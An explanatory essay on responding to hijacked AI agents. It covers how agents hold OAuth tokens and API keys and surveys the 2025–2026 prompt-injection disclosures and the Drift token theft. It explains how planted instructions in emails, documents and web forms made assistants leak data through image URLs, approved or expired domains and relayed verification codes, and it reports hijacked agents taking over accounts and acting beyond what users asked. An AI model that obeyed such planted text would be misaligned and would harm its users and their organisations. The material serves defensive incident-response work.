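# Responding to a hijacked AI agent as a compromised identity with delegated access

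## How an AI agent holds access and how it is hijacked

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, which are functions that let it send an email, query a database or open a file, for example. It often works through many steps without anyone approving each one. The agent does much of this work inside other services, using access that a person or an organisation has given it. This delegated access still belongs to them, and the agent uses it on their behalf.

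A hijacked agent follows an attacker's instructions while still using its legitimate access. Incident responders already have a routine for a similar problem, compromised user accounts. Some people would apply that routine to agents, which means finding everything the agent could reach, revoking its access, replacing secrets, checking whether data left, and warning the owners of connected services. Critics answer that an attacker who fools an agent has not necessarily stolen anything from it, so replacing its credentials may not solve the problem. Others would first check the agent's memory and settings, where an attacker's instructions can remain even after every password is changed. Judging between these views requires knowing how an agent comes to hold access and what exactly an attacker gains by hijacking it.

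### Grants, tokens and keys

An agent reads from or acts in another service through a connector. To set one up, the user typically picks the service from a menu, signs in on that service's own page, reviews the permissions the agent requests, and approves them. This process uses a standard called OAuth. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems the standard was designed to solve. Applications used to ask for people's passwords and store them, typically in readable form. They gained far more access than they needed, and a user could cut off one application only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too.

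OAuth gives the application credentials of its own instead. Four parties take part. The resource owner is the user whose mail it is. The client is the application that wants the mail, here the agent and the software around it. The resource server holds the mail. The authorization server asks the user for approval and issues the tokens. (The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, compares the authorization server to a passport office and the resource server to a bouncer, which is about right.)

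An OAuth grant records the user's permission. Based on this grant, the authorization server sends the client an access token, a string that represents a specific scope (the operations it allows) and lifetime. The client attaches the token to each request, and the resource server checks it before responding. When the token expires, the client can get a new one with the same or narrower scope by sending a refresh token, if it has one, to the authorization server. Refresh tokens last longer than access tokens and are never sent to the resource server. The agent never receives the user's password, but these tokens are generally bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use.

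Many connectors now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools and data. A program called an MCP server provides the tools, and the agent's software connects to it as a client. According to South's whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), the protocol began without any authentication. It has since adopted OAuth for servers that agents reach over the web, though authorization remains optional. Under the current rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a server that uses OAuth may accept only tokens issued for it and may not pass them on. A token leaked from a calendar server should therefore not give access to anything else.

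The calendar server must still log in to the calendar behind it, and South found no full standard for that step, only custom arrangements. One connector may therefore depend on two credentials, stored in different places and sometimes held by different companies, and a responder has to find both. Permissions also tend to grow, because when a tool needs more than the current token allows, under the MCP rules the client requests a new token that covers both the old and new scopes.

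An agent may also hold API keys, which are secret strings that a program presents to a service to prove which account it works for. An API key usually involves no consent page and often has no expiry date. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, explains that API keys persist because many services that people want to connect do not support OAuth, so the tool server asks for a key. The firm found that the official MCP servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab took their credentials from command-line arguments or environment variables, often through a configuration file. An environment variable is a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. The MCP standard itself directs tool servers that run on the user's own machine to get credentials from environment variables.

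How common each arrangement is depends on which servers are sampled. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) probed 7,973 live remote servers and found that 30.45% used OAuth, 29% used static tokens or API keys, and 40.55% had no authentication, which let any client call their tools. *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, by the security vendor Astrix, examined server code on GitHub and found that 53% of servers relied on static keys and only 8.5% used OAuth. Much of that code presumably runs on individual machines, which would explain a good part of the gap between the two studies. Either way, a responder who expects every connection to appear in a list of OAuth grants will miss some.

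### Where the credentials sit

Astrix found that 79% of the API keys it studied were passed in plain environment variables. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes the dominant pattern as giving secrets directly to the agent's own process through environment variables, local files or forwarding sockets, which lets the agent both use a credential and reveal it. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on healthcare agents, reports that an audit of one fleet found credentials in shell start-up files, in workspace files and in configuration files that any account on the machine could read.

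Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the first design of the company's hosted agent service ran the code that the Claude model wrote in the same container as the credentials. An injected instruction "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment", and an attacker who obtained the tokens could open new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered limiting what each token could do, but judged that this relied on guesses about what an increasingly capable model could not do with a limited token. Instead, it moved the tokens out of reach. A vault now holds the OAuth tokens, and when Claude calls a tool, a proxy fetches the right credential and makes the request.

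A component of this kind is a broker. The agent names the connector and the operation it wants, and the broker adds the credential to the outgoing request. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested the broker that their company sells. Code inside the sandbox made a successful authenticated request to GitHub. The researchers then looked for the credential in the environment variables and in the usual places on disk, and sent requests to three outside services that echo back whatever they receive. They did not find the credential in any of these places, and all 16 of their checks came out as predicted. Sixteen checks by a vendor on its own product show little more than that the design works as described.

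The same researchers concede that an agent that holds no secret can still carry out a destructive operation that its access allows. On their own rough scale, where 25 is worst, the broker cuts the threat of credentials leaking to other sites from 20 to 4. The score falls only from 20 to 15 for a connector with excessive permissions, and from 25 to 12 for prompt injection. These scores are expert guesses, but the pattern follows from the design, because the broker protects the credential and a fooled agent can use its access without seeing the credential.

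A broker also cannot hide secrets that no one gave it. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* describes how a key that a user pastes into a chat can be copied into the conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) adds credentials that an agent comes across in its surroundings, such as session tokens and one-time passwords sent by email. An agent with a mailbox can read those passwords even if its deployer, the person or organisation that runs it and connected it, never considered them part of its access.

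### Whose name is in the log

An agent can act under a person's identity or its own, and this affects what a responder will find afterwards. Red Canary, a security company, describes three patterns in Microsoft's Entra, a widely used system for managing sign-ins. An autonomous agent signs in as itself. A second kind of agent has its own user account, as an employee would, and can post messages in a chat channel. An assistive agent acts on behalf of a human and, according to Red Canary, can do only what both its own permissions and the user's roles allow.

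When an agent calls a service on a user's behalf, the service often logs the call exactly as if the user had made it, according to South. South favours a token that names both the user who delegated the authority and the agent that exercises it, so that the service can record both. The problem is worse with agents that operate a web browser, clicking through pages as a person would, because they bypass the controls on programmatic access and their actions are nearly impossible to tell from the user's.

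The log can be much clearer when the agent has its own identity. According to Microsoft, the agentType field in Entra's audit log shows whether an agent took part in an event. Investigators still need to know where to look, because an agent identity's activities appear with those of service principals (the accounts that applications use), while the activities of an agent's user account appear with ordinary user events. Sign-ins may appear in any of four logs, because an agent can sign in with permissions from a user or with its own.

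GitHub's audit log is a middle case. GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise* explains that when someone acts through a token instead of the website, the log keeps a hash of that token (a fingerprint from which nobody can recover the original), the type of access and, where they apply, the scopes. A responder who has the token can compute the same hash and find every event associated with it. GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* also lists fields that record whether the actor was an agent and which OAuth application was involved. Responders can use these records to separate the agent's requests from what the user did in a browser, but not to separate the requests the user wanted from those the attacker induced, because the same agent made both with the same token.

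None of this is settled practice, so the quality of the log varies from one connected service to the next, even within a single incident. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed to explore problems including how to distinguish agents from humans and how to tie each action to an identity. The US standards agency NIST was still gathering comments on both in early 2026.

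### Four routes to trouble

Prompt injection means planting instructions in content that an agent reads, such as a document, email, web page or support ticket, so that the agent obeys them as if they came from its user. It works because the model receives the user's request and the retrieved text together and cannot reliably tell instructions from information. The attacker needs no account or password. Dehghantanha (2026) points out in *SoK* that the attacker may never touch the system at all, because controlling a page or file that someone else's agent will fetch is enough.

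A poisoned tool is a tool, plug-in or tool server whose code or description an attacker has written or altered to misdirect the agent or steal from it. Whether the attack is in the code or the description matters because a model may refuse a malicious instruction, but malicious code runs regardless of how the model judges it. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), which sorts 284 attacks from 98 sources, counts two attacks through the same file as different if one depends on the model following instructions and the other on software running.

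From the responder's side, trouble arrives by one of four routes:

1. Planted instructions misdirect the agent, but no credential leaves. The agent forwards mail, deletes files or copies records for the attacker, using access that remains in its proper place.
2. The misdirected agent reads a credential and sends it out. The credential may be one of the agent's own, or one that it found in a file or a message.
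3. A poisoned tool or tool server takes what passes through it. That can include the text of requests, the data in the replies and any credential the tool received in order to do its job.
4. Attackers breach the company that runs the agent or the connector, and steal the tokens it has stored for its customers.

Misdirection and a leaked credential differ in how much the attacker still depends on the agent. If no credential has leaked, the attacker can act only through the agent, and only while it keeps reading and following the attacker's instructions. The loss can still be large, because an agent can send out many documents in a single session. An attacker who holds a working key no longer needs the agent and can use the key from another machine, even after the deployer has switched the agent off. A broker makes a leaked credential much less likely but barely reduces the risk of misdirection.

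The loss from a poisoned tool depends on where the tool ran. A remote server receives whatever the agent sends it, along with the token issued for that server. A tool on the user's own machine may be able to read the environment it shares with the agent, including every key in it. It can do this without giving the model any instructions, so the conversation transcript can look normal. Truong-Le and colleagues stress that attackers often insert something for an agent to act on later, so the first bad action in a log may come well after the first bad input.

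In the first three routes, the attacker makes use of the agent or some part of its equipment. When the company behind the agent is breached, the agent itself may behave correctly throughout. Kenney and colleagues describe an early case at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and applications. On 1 June 2024, it disclosed unauthorized access to the secrets of its hosted applications and advised affected users to rotate them, which means issuing new secrets and invalidating the old ones. The disclosure did not establish that the intruders had taken or used every secret, but users had to act as though they might have.

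Much of the practice now recommended for hijacked agents nonetheless comes from breaches of this sort, including several of the larger incidents of 2025 and 2026. In a breach of stored tokens, the attacker holds credentials, and revoking them is plainly right. Evidence from these breaches does not by itself show that the same measures suit an agent that merely obeyed a bad document.

### How responders handle an ordinary compromised account

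When an attacker gets into an employee's account, perhaps with a phished password, the responders first disable the account or at least block new sign-ins. They revoke its sessions, because a browser or app that is already signed in may otherwise keep its access. They reset the password and check the second factor, in case the intruder enrolled their own phone. Then they review what the account did while the intruder had it, including where the sign-ins came from, which files it opened, whether anyone added a mail-forwarding rule, and which outside applications it authorised. They notify the people affected, inside and sometimes outside the organisation, and restore the account once they are satisfied that only its owner can use it. Much of the review relies on the intruder looking different from the owner, such as by using an unfamiliar address or device, or by signing in at odd hours.

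### An invented example

In an invented example, an employee connects an assistant to a mailbox of 40,000 messages, a drive of 12,000 files and a code host with 30 repositories, each through an OAuth grant that allows reading and writing. The employer adds a read-only connection to the customer database under the assistant's own identity. A broker holds the credentials for all four connections, so the model cannot read them. But it can read three files on the drive that contain live keys, which colleagues once pasted in and forgot.

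At 09:00 the assistant opens a document shared by someone outside the company and begins to follow instructions hidden in it. At 11:20 the employee notices something is wrong and calls the security team, which now has 140 minutes to account for. No unfamiliar device has signed in, and the drive's log lists the assistant's requests under the name of the employee, who was also at work that morning. The attacker probably holds no key unless the assistant opened at least one of the three files, in which case the attacker may have a way in that no longer depends on the assistant.

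## What the 2025 disclosures about assistant connectors showed

Between June and September 2025, four security companies each got a widely used assistant to leak its user's data by planting instructions in something it would read. None needed the user's password or the assistant's tokens. In a fifth case, also in September, a fake email tool copied its users' messages to its author. All sides of the debate over how to respond to a hijack accept these five cases.

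Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argued that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines three things: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker can write, and a way to send information out. A mailbox connector gives an agent the first two, because the mailbox holds private data and anyone can send email to it. Vendors had already worked to block the third, and much of the ingenuity in the four attacks was in bypassing those blocks.

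### Leaks through the user's browser

Aim Labs, then Aim Security's research department, published the first of the four attacks on 11 June 2025 under the name EchoLeak. It targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats. As Ravia explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025), an attacker only had to send the employee an email, from any address. The employee did not have to open it. If they later asked Copilot about a subject that the email seemed to cover, Copilot could retrieve it along with genuine documents and follow the instructions in it.

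Only employees can use Copilot, so the attacker still needed a way to receive the data. Aim Labs used images, which the employee's browser automatically fetches from the web address given in Copilot's answer. If the model has written confidential text into that address, whoever runs the server can read it. Microsoft had a classifier that screened incoming text for injected instructions, Copilot removed outside links from its answers, and the browser loaded images only from an approved list of sites. Aim Labs got past all three defences, the last by routing the request through a Microsoft service on the approved list. It also got Copilot to leave the malicious email out of its cited sources, so the employee would have had little reason to suspect the email.

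The leak could include anything in the model's context, which is the text the model is working from at the time. Ravia lists the whole chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched from the company's files and mail, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. At any one moment this is less than everything Copilot could have looked up, so a responder would need to know what Copilot had fetched to determine what was exposed.

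Zenity, another security company, demonstrated a similar leak from ChatGPT at the Black Hat conference in August 2025. ChatGPT had recently gained connectors to services such as Google Drive, SharePoint and GitHub. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a document with instructions in white text too small for a person to notice. When the user uploads it and asks for a summary, ChatGPT searches the connected Google Drive for API keys and puts them into the address of an image. OpenAI's software checked image addresses before loading them and blocked Zenity's first attempt. A second attempt succeeded by using an address at a large cloud-storage provider that the check allowed.

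The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reports that the user did not have to upload the document. Someone could share it into the user's Drive, where ChatGPT might come across it while handling a harmless request about a meeting. The article also reports that the attack could transfer only small amounts of data, not entire documents. That limit protects a contract or a customer list much better than it protects an API key, which is usually a few dozen characters long. Zenity's attacker could misdirect the assistant without a credential and steal credentials that would work without the assistant. The attacker was looking for files like the three forgotten ones in the invented example.

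On 25 September 2025, the security company Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce. Agentforce runs agents inside a company's customer relationship management system (CRM), which holds its customer and sales records. Many companies let potential customers, or leads, fill in a web form that feeds directly into the CRM. According to Noma's report, which Nytro (2025) reposted as *ForcedLeak*, the researchers put their instructions in the form's description field. That field accepts 42,000 characters, while the others they looked at accept 80 at most. The text stayed in the database until an employee asked the agent to read that lead and reply to it. The agent then collected the email addresses of the company's other leads and sent them out through an image. Salesforce also had an approved list of sites for images, but one domain on the list had expired, and Noma bought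 it for $5.

Noma's demonstration extracted email addresses. Its report says an attacker could also have reached sales plans, internal communications and years of customer history. That is plausible for an agent with broad access to a CRM, but the researchers did not extract any of that data.

The researchers who found EchoLeak and AgentFlayer call them zero-click attacks because the victim does not have to click on anything malicious. In all of these cases, though, a user had to ask the assistant to do something it was meant for, such as summarising a document or answering an enquiry, so advice to be careful would not have helped much. Because the planted text takes effect only after such a request, the date on the email or form does not show when data left.

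### A leak from the provider's own servers

The security company Radware found a different way to extract data. Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that reads sources for five to thirty minutes and then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail and let it browse the web. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a test in which an email carried instructions in text the recipient could not see. The user asked for research on the day's emails about a new employee. Deep Research read a genuine email from the HR department and the attacker's email, then opened a URL that contained the employee's name and home address.

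In the other three attacks, the user's browser sent the data out in a web request, so an employer that monitored its staff's web traffic had some chance of catching it. Deep Research opened the address from OpenAI's servers, so the request never crossed the employer's network, and nothing unusual appeared on the user's screen. Zenity had to get round an image check, but Radware found no comparable limit on the sites the agent could open. An employer's ordinary security tools could therefore have worked properly and recorded nothing, a serious problem for anyone trying to establish later whether data left.

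Radware's first attempts failed because the agent recognised the requests as malicious. Later versions worked some of the time, and the final version worked every time in repeated tests, although Radware does not say how many it ran. The early failures show that the model's training offered some protection, but an attacker can refine an attack the same way on their own account before sending it to a real target.

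Radware tested only Gmail. It argues that the same approach should work through any connector that brings text into the agent, including shared files, calendar invitations, sales records, Teams messages and GitHub issue descriptions. This inference from how Deep Research works looks reasonable, since Zenity and Noma had already used a document and a sales record to attack other systems.

### A tool that copied the mail

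Postmark is a service that companies use to send email. A developer with no connection to the company published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. The developer had copied the code of Postmark's genuine server, and for fifteen versions the package let an assistant send email, as users expected. Version 1.0.16 appeared on 17 September 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*. The security company Koi found that this version had a new line of code that added the developer as a hidden recipient of every email the tool sent.

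The model played no part in the theft. It called the tool to send an email, the tool returned a success message, and the email arrived. The mail logs would show the theft as an extra recipient on each message. Koi contacted the developer, who did not reply but deleted the package from npm. Existing installations kept working and kept copying their users' mail. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, listed the package as malicious on 26 September, nine days after the bad version came out.

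Postmark-mcp is the only one of the five cases known to involve an attacker who was not a researcher. It is also the only one in which a better-trained model would not have helped prevent the attack.

### What the vendors changed and what they told customers

Microsoft had several months to deal with EchoLeak before it became public. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs contacted the company in January 2025 and that Microsoft finished its patch in May. Customers had nothing to install because Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft told them they didn't need to take any action. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim Labs knew, no administrator's setting would have prevented the attack.

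OpenAI quickly patched the specific flaw behind AgentFlayer, but The Decoder notes that the underlying method remained technically possible. Zenity offered users little beyond a general warning to be cautious. Radware reported ShadowLeak to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware, which was also recruiting customers to test its own product for protecting agents, advised companies to strip hidden text from emails before an agent reads them and to monitor whether the agent's actions still match what the user asked for.

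Salesforce took back the expired domain and, from 8 September, blocked Agentforce from sending output to addresses outside an approved list. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed, or the agents might stop working properly. Noma also told customers to search their existing leads for suspicious entries. That advice would apply to any of these attacks, since a patch does not remove instructions already planted. In *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*, Martin (2025) quotes a Salesforce spokesperson who confirmed the patches and described the security of prompt injection as "a complex and evolving area".

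The Salesforce fix blocks a route for sending data out, but an agent can still read a planted instruction and follow it. An attacker who wanted to alter records instead of stealing them might not need such a route. Blocking every route is also hard. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* examines OpenAI's later account of how it restricts the addresses that ChatGPT may open. A bypass first described in 2023 still works, as OpenAI acknowledges in its paper. The bypass leaks only a little information at a time, but AgentFlayer showed that a small amount can be enough for an attacker.

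None of the advice for the four assistant attacks included revoking a connector's grant or rotating a credential. The researchers were announcing flaws, most of them already fixed, and had no particular victim to help, so the omission doesn't show that these steps are pointless when an assistant has merely obeyed a malicious document. Anyone whose assistant had sent out API keys would have needed to rotate them even after the flaw was patched.

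In the postmark-mcp case, which involved an actual thief, the advice to users covered credentials from the start. Koi told users to uninstall the package, search their mail logs, and rotate any credentials they had emailed while the bad version was running. Postmark gave nearly the same advice, but asked users to "consider" rotating those credentials and stressed that its own service was unaffected. Neither mentions the key that the package must have used to send mail through a user's Postmark account, perhaps because the added line did not steal it. Even so, a program written by a thief had had access to that key.

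| | EchoLeak | AgentFlayer | ShadowLeak | ForcedLeak | postmark-mcp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Finder and date** | Aim Labs, June 2025 | Zenity, August 2025 | Radware, September 2025 | Noma, September 2025 | Koi, September 2025 |
| **Product** | Microsoft 365 Copilot | ChatGPT with connectors | ChatGPT Deep Research | Salesforce Agentforce | Fake MCP server for Postmark |
| **Where the instructions were** | Email | Document | Email | Website form | No instructions; the theft was in the code |
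| **Data within reach** | Mail, files and chats | Google Drive and other connected services | Gmail and other connected services | Customer and sales records | Every email sent with the tool |
| **How data left** | Image request from the user's browser | Image request from the user's browser | Web request from OpenAI's servers | Image request from the user's browser | Hidden copy of each email |
| **What the user did** | Asked about a related subject | Uploaded the document, or asked an unrelated question | Asked for research on recent emails | Asked the agent to answer a lead | Installed the tool and sent email |
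| **Response** | Microsoft patched its servers | OpenAI patched the specific flaw | OpenAI patched it without announcement | Salesforce restricted output to approved addresses | Postmark issued a warning; the developer deleted the package |
| **Advice to customers** | No action needed | General caution | Strip hidden text; monitor the agent | List approved addresses; search old leads | Uninstall; check mail logs; rotate emailed credentials |
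| **Known real attacks** | None | None reported | None reported | None reported | Yes, with an unknown number of victims |

### Whether the pattern lasted into 2026

Similar leaks continued to appear in new places. *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) described a Copilot flaw that exposed company files and sign-in authentication codes. That August, *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Atlassian had fixed a flaw that let a single crafted link make its Rovo assistant send out company data. On 5 December, eighteen months after EchoLeak, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more methods of attacking Copilot, together called ReLeak.

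After OpenAI introduced mitigations for ShadowLeak, Radware found a successor attack on ChatGPT, called ZombieAgent, that again sent data directly from OpenAI's servers. According to aggregoctt's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a reposted news article, the attack also planted entries in the assistant's long-term memory.

The most serious findings of the year concerned AI browsers, which an agent can operate for the user. OpenAI launched one, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that researchers soon steered it with a few words hidden in a Google Doc. In August 2026, Zenity presented a much larger set of attacks at Black Hat. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* covers Atlas, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge.

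Attackers reached the agents through familiar routes, including an email in an inbox that the user asked Claude to summarise, a calendar invitation that the user asked Comet to accept, and a link under a popular social media post. Once hijacked, Claude in Chrome sent out the victim's Gmail, shared their entire Google Drive with the attacker and helped the attacker take over their Slack, X and Claude accounts. It did so even in a mode that requires it to ask before acting. Comet read files on the victim's computer and gave the attacker control of their password manager. Atlas sent phishing messages from the victim's WhatsApp account. When it could not complete an Amazon purchase itself, it asked Amazon's shopping assistant to place the order.

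SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* explains how an attacker can take over a Slack or X account by hijacking an agent that reads the user's email. The service emails a verification code when someone signs in or resets a password, and the hijacked agent passes the code to the attacker. The attacker doesn't need to steal a credential to start the attack.

An AI browser also works through websites where the user is already signed in. The agent acts with the user's identity and permissions, according to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*. A responder may therefore find no OAuth grant to revoke. Switching off the agent would not recover a captured Slack account or stop the sharing of a Drive. In another of Zenity's tests, Atlas added the attacker to a private GitHub repository, and the attacker would also keep that access until someone removed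 it.

Vendors disagreed about whether they had anything to fix. Perplexity blocked Comet's access to local files, and Zenity bypassed the block twice. Zenity reported the Claude attack to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026, and Anthropic classified the report as "informative", a label for reports that a company does not think require a fix. OpenAI acknowledged the report on Atlas in January 2026. The Claude and Atlas attacks both remained unpatched when SecurityWeek wrote about them in August. CTech reports that some of the companies regarded the behaviour as intended. They have a point, since people use these browsers so that an agent can read something on one site and act on another. For the same reason, customers cannot count on a patch to fix the problem the way one largely did for EchoLeak.

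### Demonstrations and victims

The researchers were the only known attackers in the four assistant attacks of 2025 and in Zenity's browser tests. Their work shows that a misdirected assistant can expose connected data even when no one has stolen a password or token. The vendors' patches are good evidence that the flaws were real, which is useful because everyone who found them sells protection against such attacks. The demonstrations do not show how often criminals use these methods.

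Of these flaws, EchoLeak has the best evidence on whether attackers exploited it. Microsoft said that no one had, and Aim Labs knew of no affected customers. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) dates the analyses confirming this to 12 June, the day after disclosure. In GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the flaw's public record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists its exploitation as "none". But CISA recorded that judgement only three days after the disclosure, and Microsoft was by far the best placed to check what had happened on its own servers in the months before the patch. The conclusion that no one exploited the flaw therefore rests mostly on Microsoft's word. The evidence is weaker for AgentFlayer, ShadowLeak and ForcedLeak, because the finders and vendors reported no victims but did not describe looking for any.

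Severity scores do not help with this, because they measure what an attacker could do. In the same record, Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The two differ partly over whether the flaw let an attacker affect anything beyond the vulnerable product, which is hard to decide for an assistant built to access other services.

Incident databases can also blur the difference between a test and an attack. The OECD's entry on Zenity's browser research, *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches*, includes an AI-generated assessment that the harm "is realized, not just potential". That assessment is based on WhatsApp messages that a hijacked agent sent during the researchers' demonstration. An estimate of victims based on such entries would include attacks staged for conference talks.

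Even for postmark-mcp, a real theft, there is no reliable count of the organisations affected or the emails stolen. Koi's estimate, which it openly calls a guess, assumes that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, or about 300 organisations. It also assumes that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily. ThaiCERT reports 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm, which is hard to reconcile with 1,500 every week. If the ThaiCERT figure includes the fifteen harmless versions, some of those users may never have installed the malicious one. Downloads also include repeat installations and automated copies, so the number of organisations affected could be well below 300.

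Attacks in the summer of 2025 did have many identifiable victims, but they involved stolen tokens, such as those taken from Drift, a chat assistant for sales teams.

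## The case for treating a hijacked agent as a compromised account

People who would treat a hijacked agent as a compromised account start with its identity, meaning the account it acts under and all its keys, tokens and permissions. Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI03* (2026), a security vendor's guide, summarizes the view as "Compromise one agent, inherit all its permissions."

Whoever steers a hijacked agent can do anything the agent's identity is permitted to do. The services it connects to receive valid credentials, so they cannot distinguish the attacker's requests from the user's. At first, responders don't know what the attacker did, and waiting to find out gives the attacker more time. They should therefore assume that everything the agent can reach is exposed, cut off its access, and narrow that assumption as evidence comes in.

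A service that doubts a person's identity can ask them to sign in again, perhaps with a code from their phone. Adversa AI points out that an agent only presents a token, so the service has no one to ask and treats whoever holds the token as the agent. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, adds that each service checks tokens on its own. When one company revokes an agent's credentials, it has no standard way to warn the other services the agent uses.

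Kolhe imagines an agent connected to HubSpot, Salesforce and Gong, three products for sales teams. An instruction hidden in a HubSpot record makes the agent forward sales opportunities from Salesforce to an outside address. The agent reads the instruction with one credential and acts on it with another, so the request looks ordinary in Salesforce, which has no access to the HubSpot record that prompted it. A responder who cleaned up only HubSpot would miss the data taken from Salesforce.

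Kolhe leads product strategy for AI agents at Okta, which sells identity software, and some of the recommended remedies are Okta products. Auth0, an Okta brand, goes further in *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026), calling an identity layer the best way to stop an attacker from hijacking an agent's goals. That claim is too strong, because identity controls can't stop a model from obeying a planted instruction. Good controls can limit what the agent can do next, and they give a responder a way to cut off its access.

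Cutting an agent's access before anyone knows what happened can be justified when the damage it might prevent is much larger than the loss it causes. Suppose that disconnecting the assistant in the invented example would cost $2,000 in lost work, and that a thief with a working key would do $200,000 of damage. Disconnecting it is worthwhile if there is more than a 1% chance that doing so prevents the theft. A similar imbalance leads responders to disable an employee's account on suspicion alone. This reasoning holds only if disconnecting the agent would prevent the damage, and critics of the approach doubt that it would when no credential has leaked.

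### The Drift token thefts

The main precedent is an August 2025 campaign against customers of Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Salesloft, a sales software company, had bought Drift in February 2024. Customers used OAuth grants to give the chatbot access to their Salesforce systems, and Drift could connect to 58 outside tools in all.

Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, traced the attack to Salesloft's GitHub account. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, an intruder got into that account between March and June 2025, downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows. The intruder then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens that Drift held for its customers.

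SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) argues that Salesloft had made its AWS environment depend on GitHub by keeping deployment secrets there. CyberScoop reported in September that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into either one. Salesloft's cloud held Drift's tokens, so a break-in there exposed customers' data too, though SpecterOps adds that most customers probably thought of Drift as just another approved Salesforce app.

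*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the campaign, reports that the exports from Salesforce ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thief first ran queries that counted each customer's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, and then exported large volumes of data. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* quotes Google analysts who said that the thief automated the work with a Python tool, and that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of every organisation linked to Drift.

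Google judged that the thief mainly wanted to collect more credentials. After copying the data out, the thief searched it for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a cloud data service. People paste credentials into support tickets, and AJC's *At least 700 organizations potentially impacted by hack of Atlanta tech firm* (2025) reports that a Google Cloud spokesperson confirmed the stolen data included victims' secrets. Cloudflare alone lost 104 API tokens this way. When Google published its first report, Mandiant had not seen anyone use the stolen credentials, but each one that still worked could give the thief access to a system that Drift had never connected to.

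Salesloft issued its first alert on 19 August. The next day, it and Salesforce revoked all the Drift application's active access and refresh tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. Google said the attacks stopped at that point. They may have been nearly over anyway, since the last exports Google dated took place two days before the tokens were revoked.

When Google published its account on 26 August, Salesloft was still saying that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google found that the thief had also taken tokens for Drift Email, which connected to Google Workspace, and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Google revoked those tokens and disabled the connection between Workspace and Drift. It now advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to Drift as potentially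 compromised, to revoke and rotate the credentials for each connected application, and to search each connected system for signs of intrusion.

Others widened their response too. Salesforce disabled its own connection to Drift and, as The Stack (2025) reported, Drift's connections to Slack and Pardot, which Salesforce also owns. Salesloft told customers who had connected services with API keys to replace those keys themselves. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift compromised en masse, impacting all third-party integrations* reports that Mandiant had found one victim that might be a former Drift customer but had not yet confirmed this. If so, Drift still had access after the customer stopped using the product. According to The Record's *Salesloft hacker broke into GitHub*, Salesloft eventually took Drift offline and changed the stolen credentials, and Mandiant's findings supported Salesloft's view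 that it had contained the incident.

Google estimated that the campaign had potentially affected more than 700 organisations. It kept that estimate after 28 August, although the list of affected services had grown. Salesforce referred only to a "small number of customers". Later accounts tend to drop the word "potentially". Adversa AI, for example, writes that more than 700 organisations were breached. The number that lost data could be lower, because some Drift users did not lose Salesforce records.

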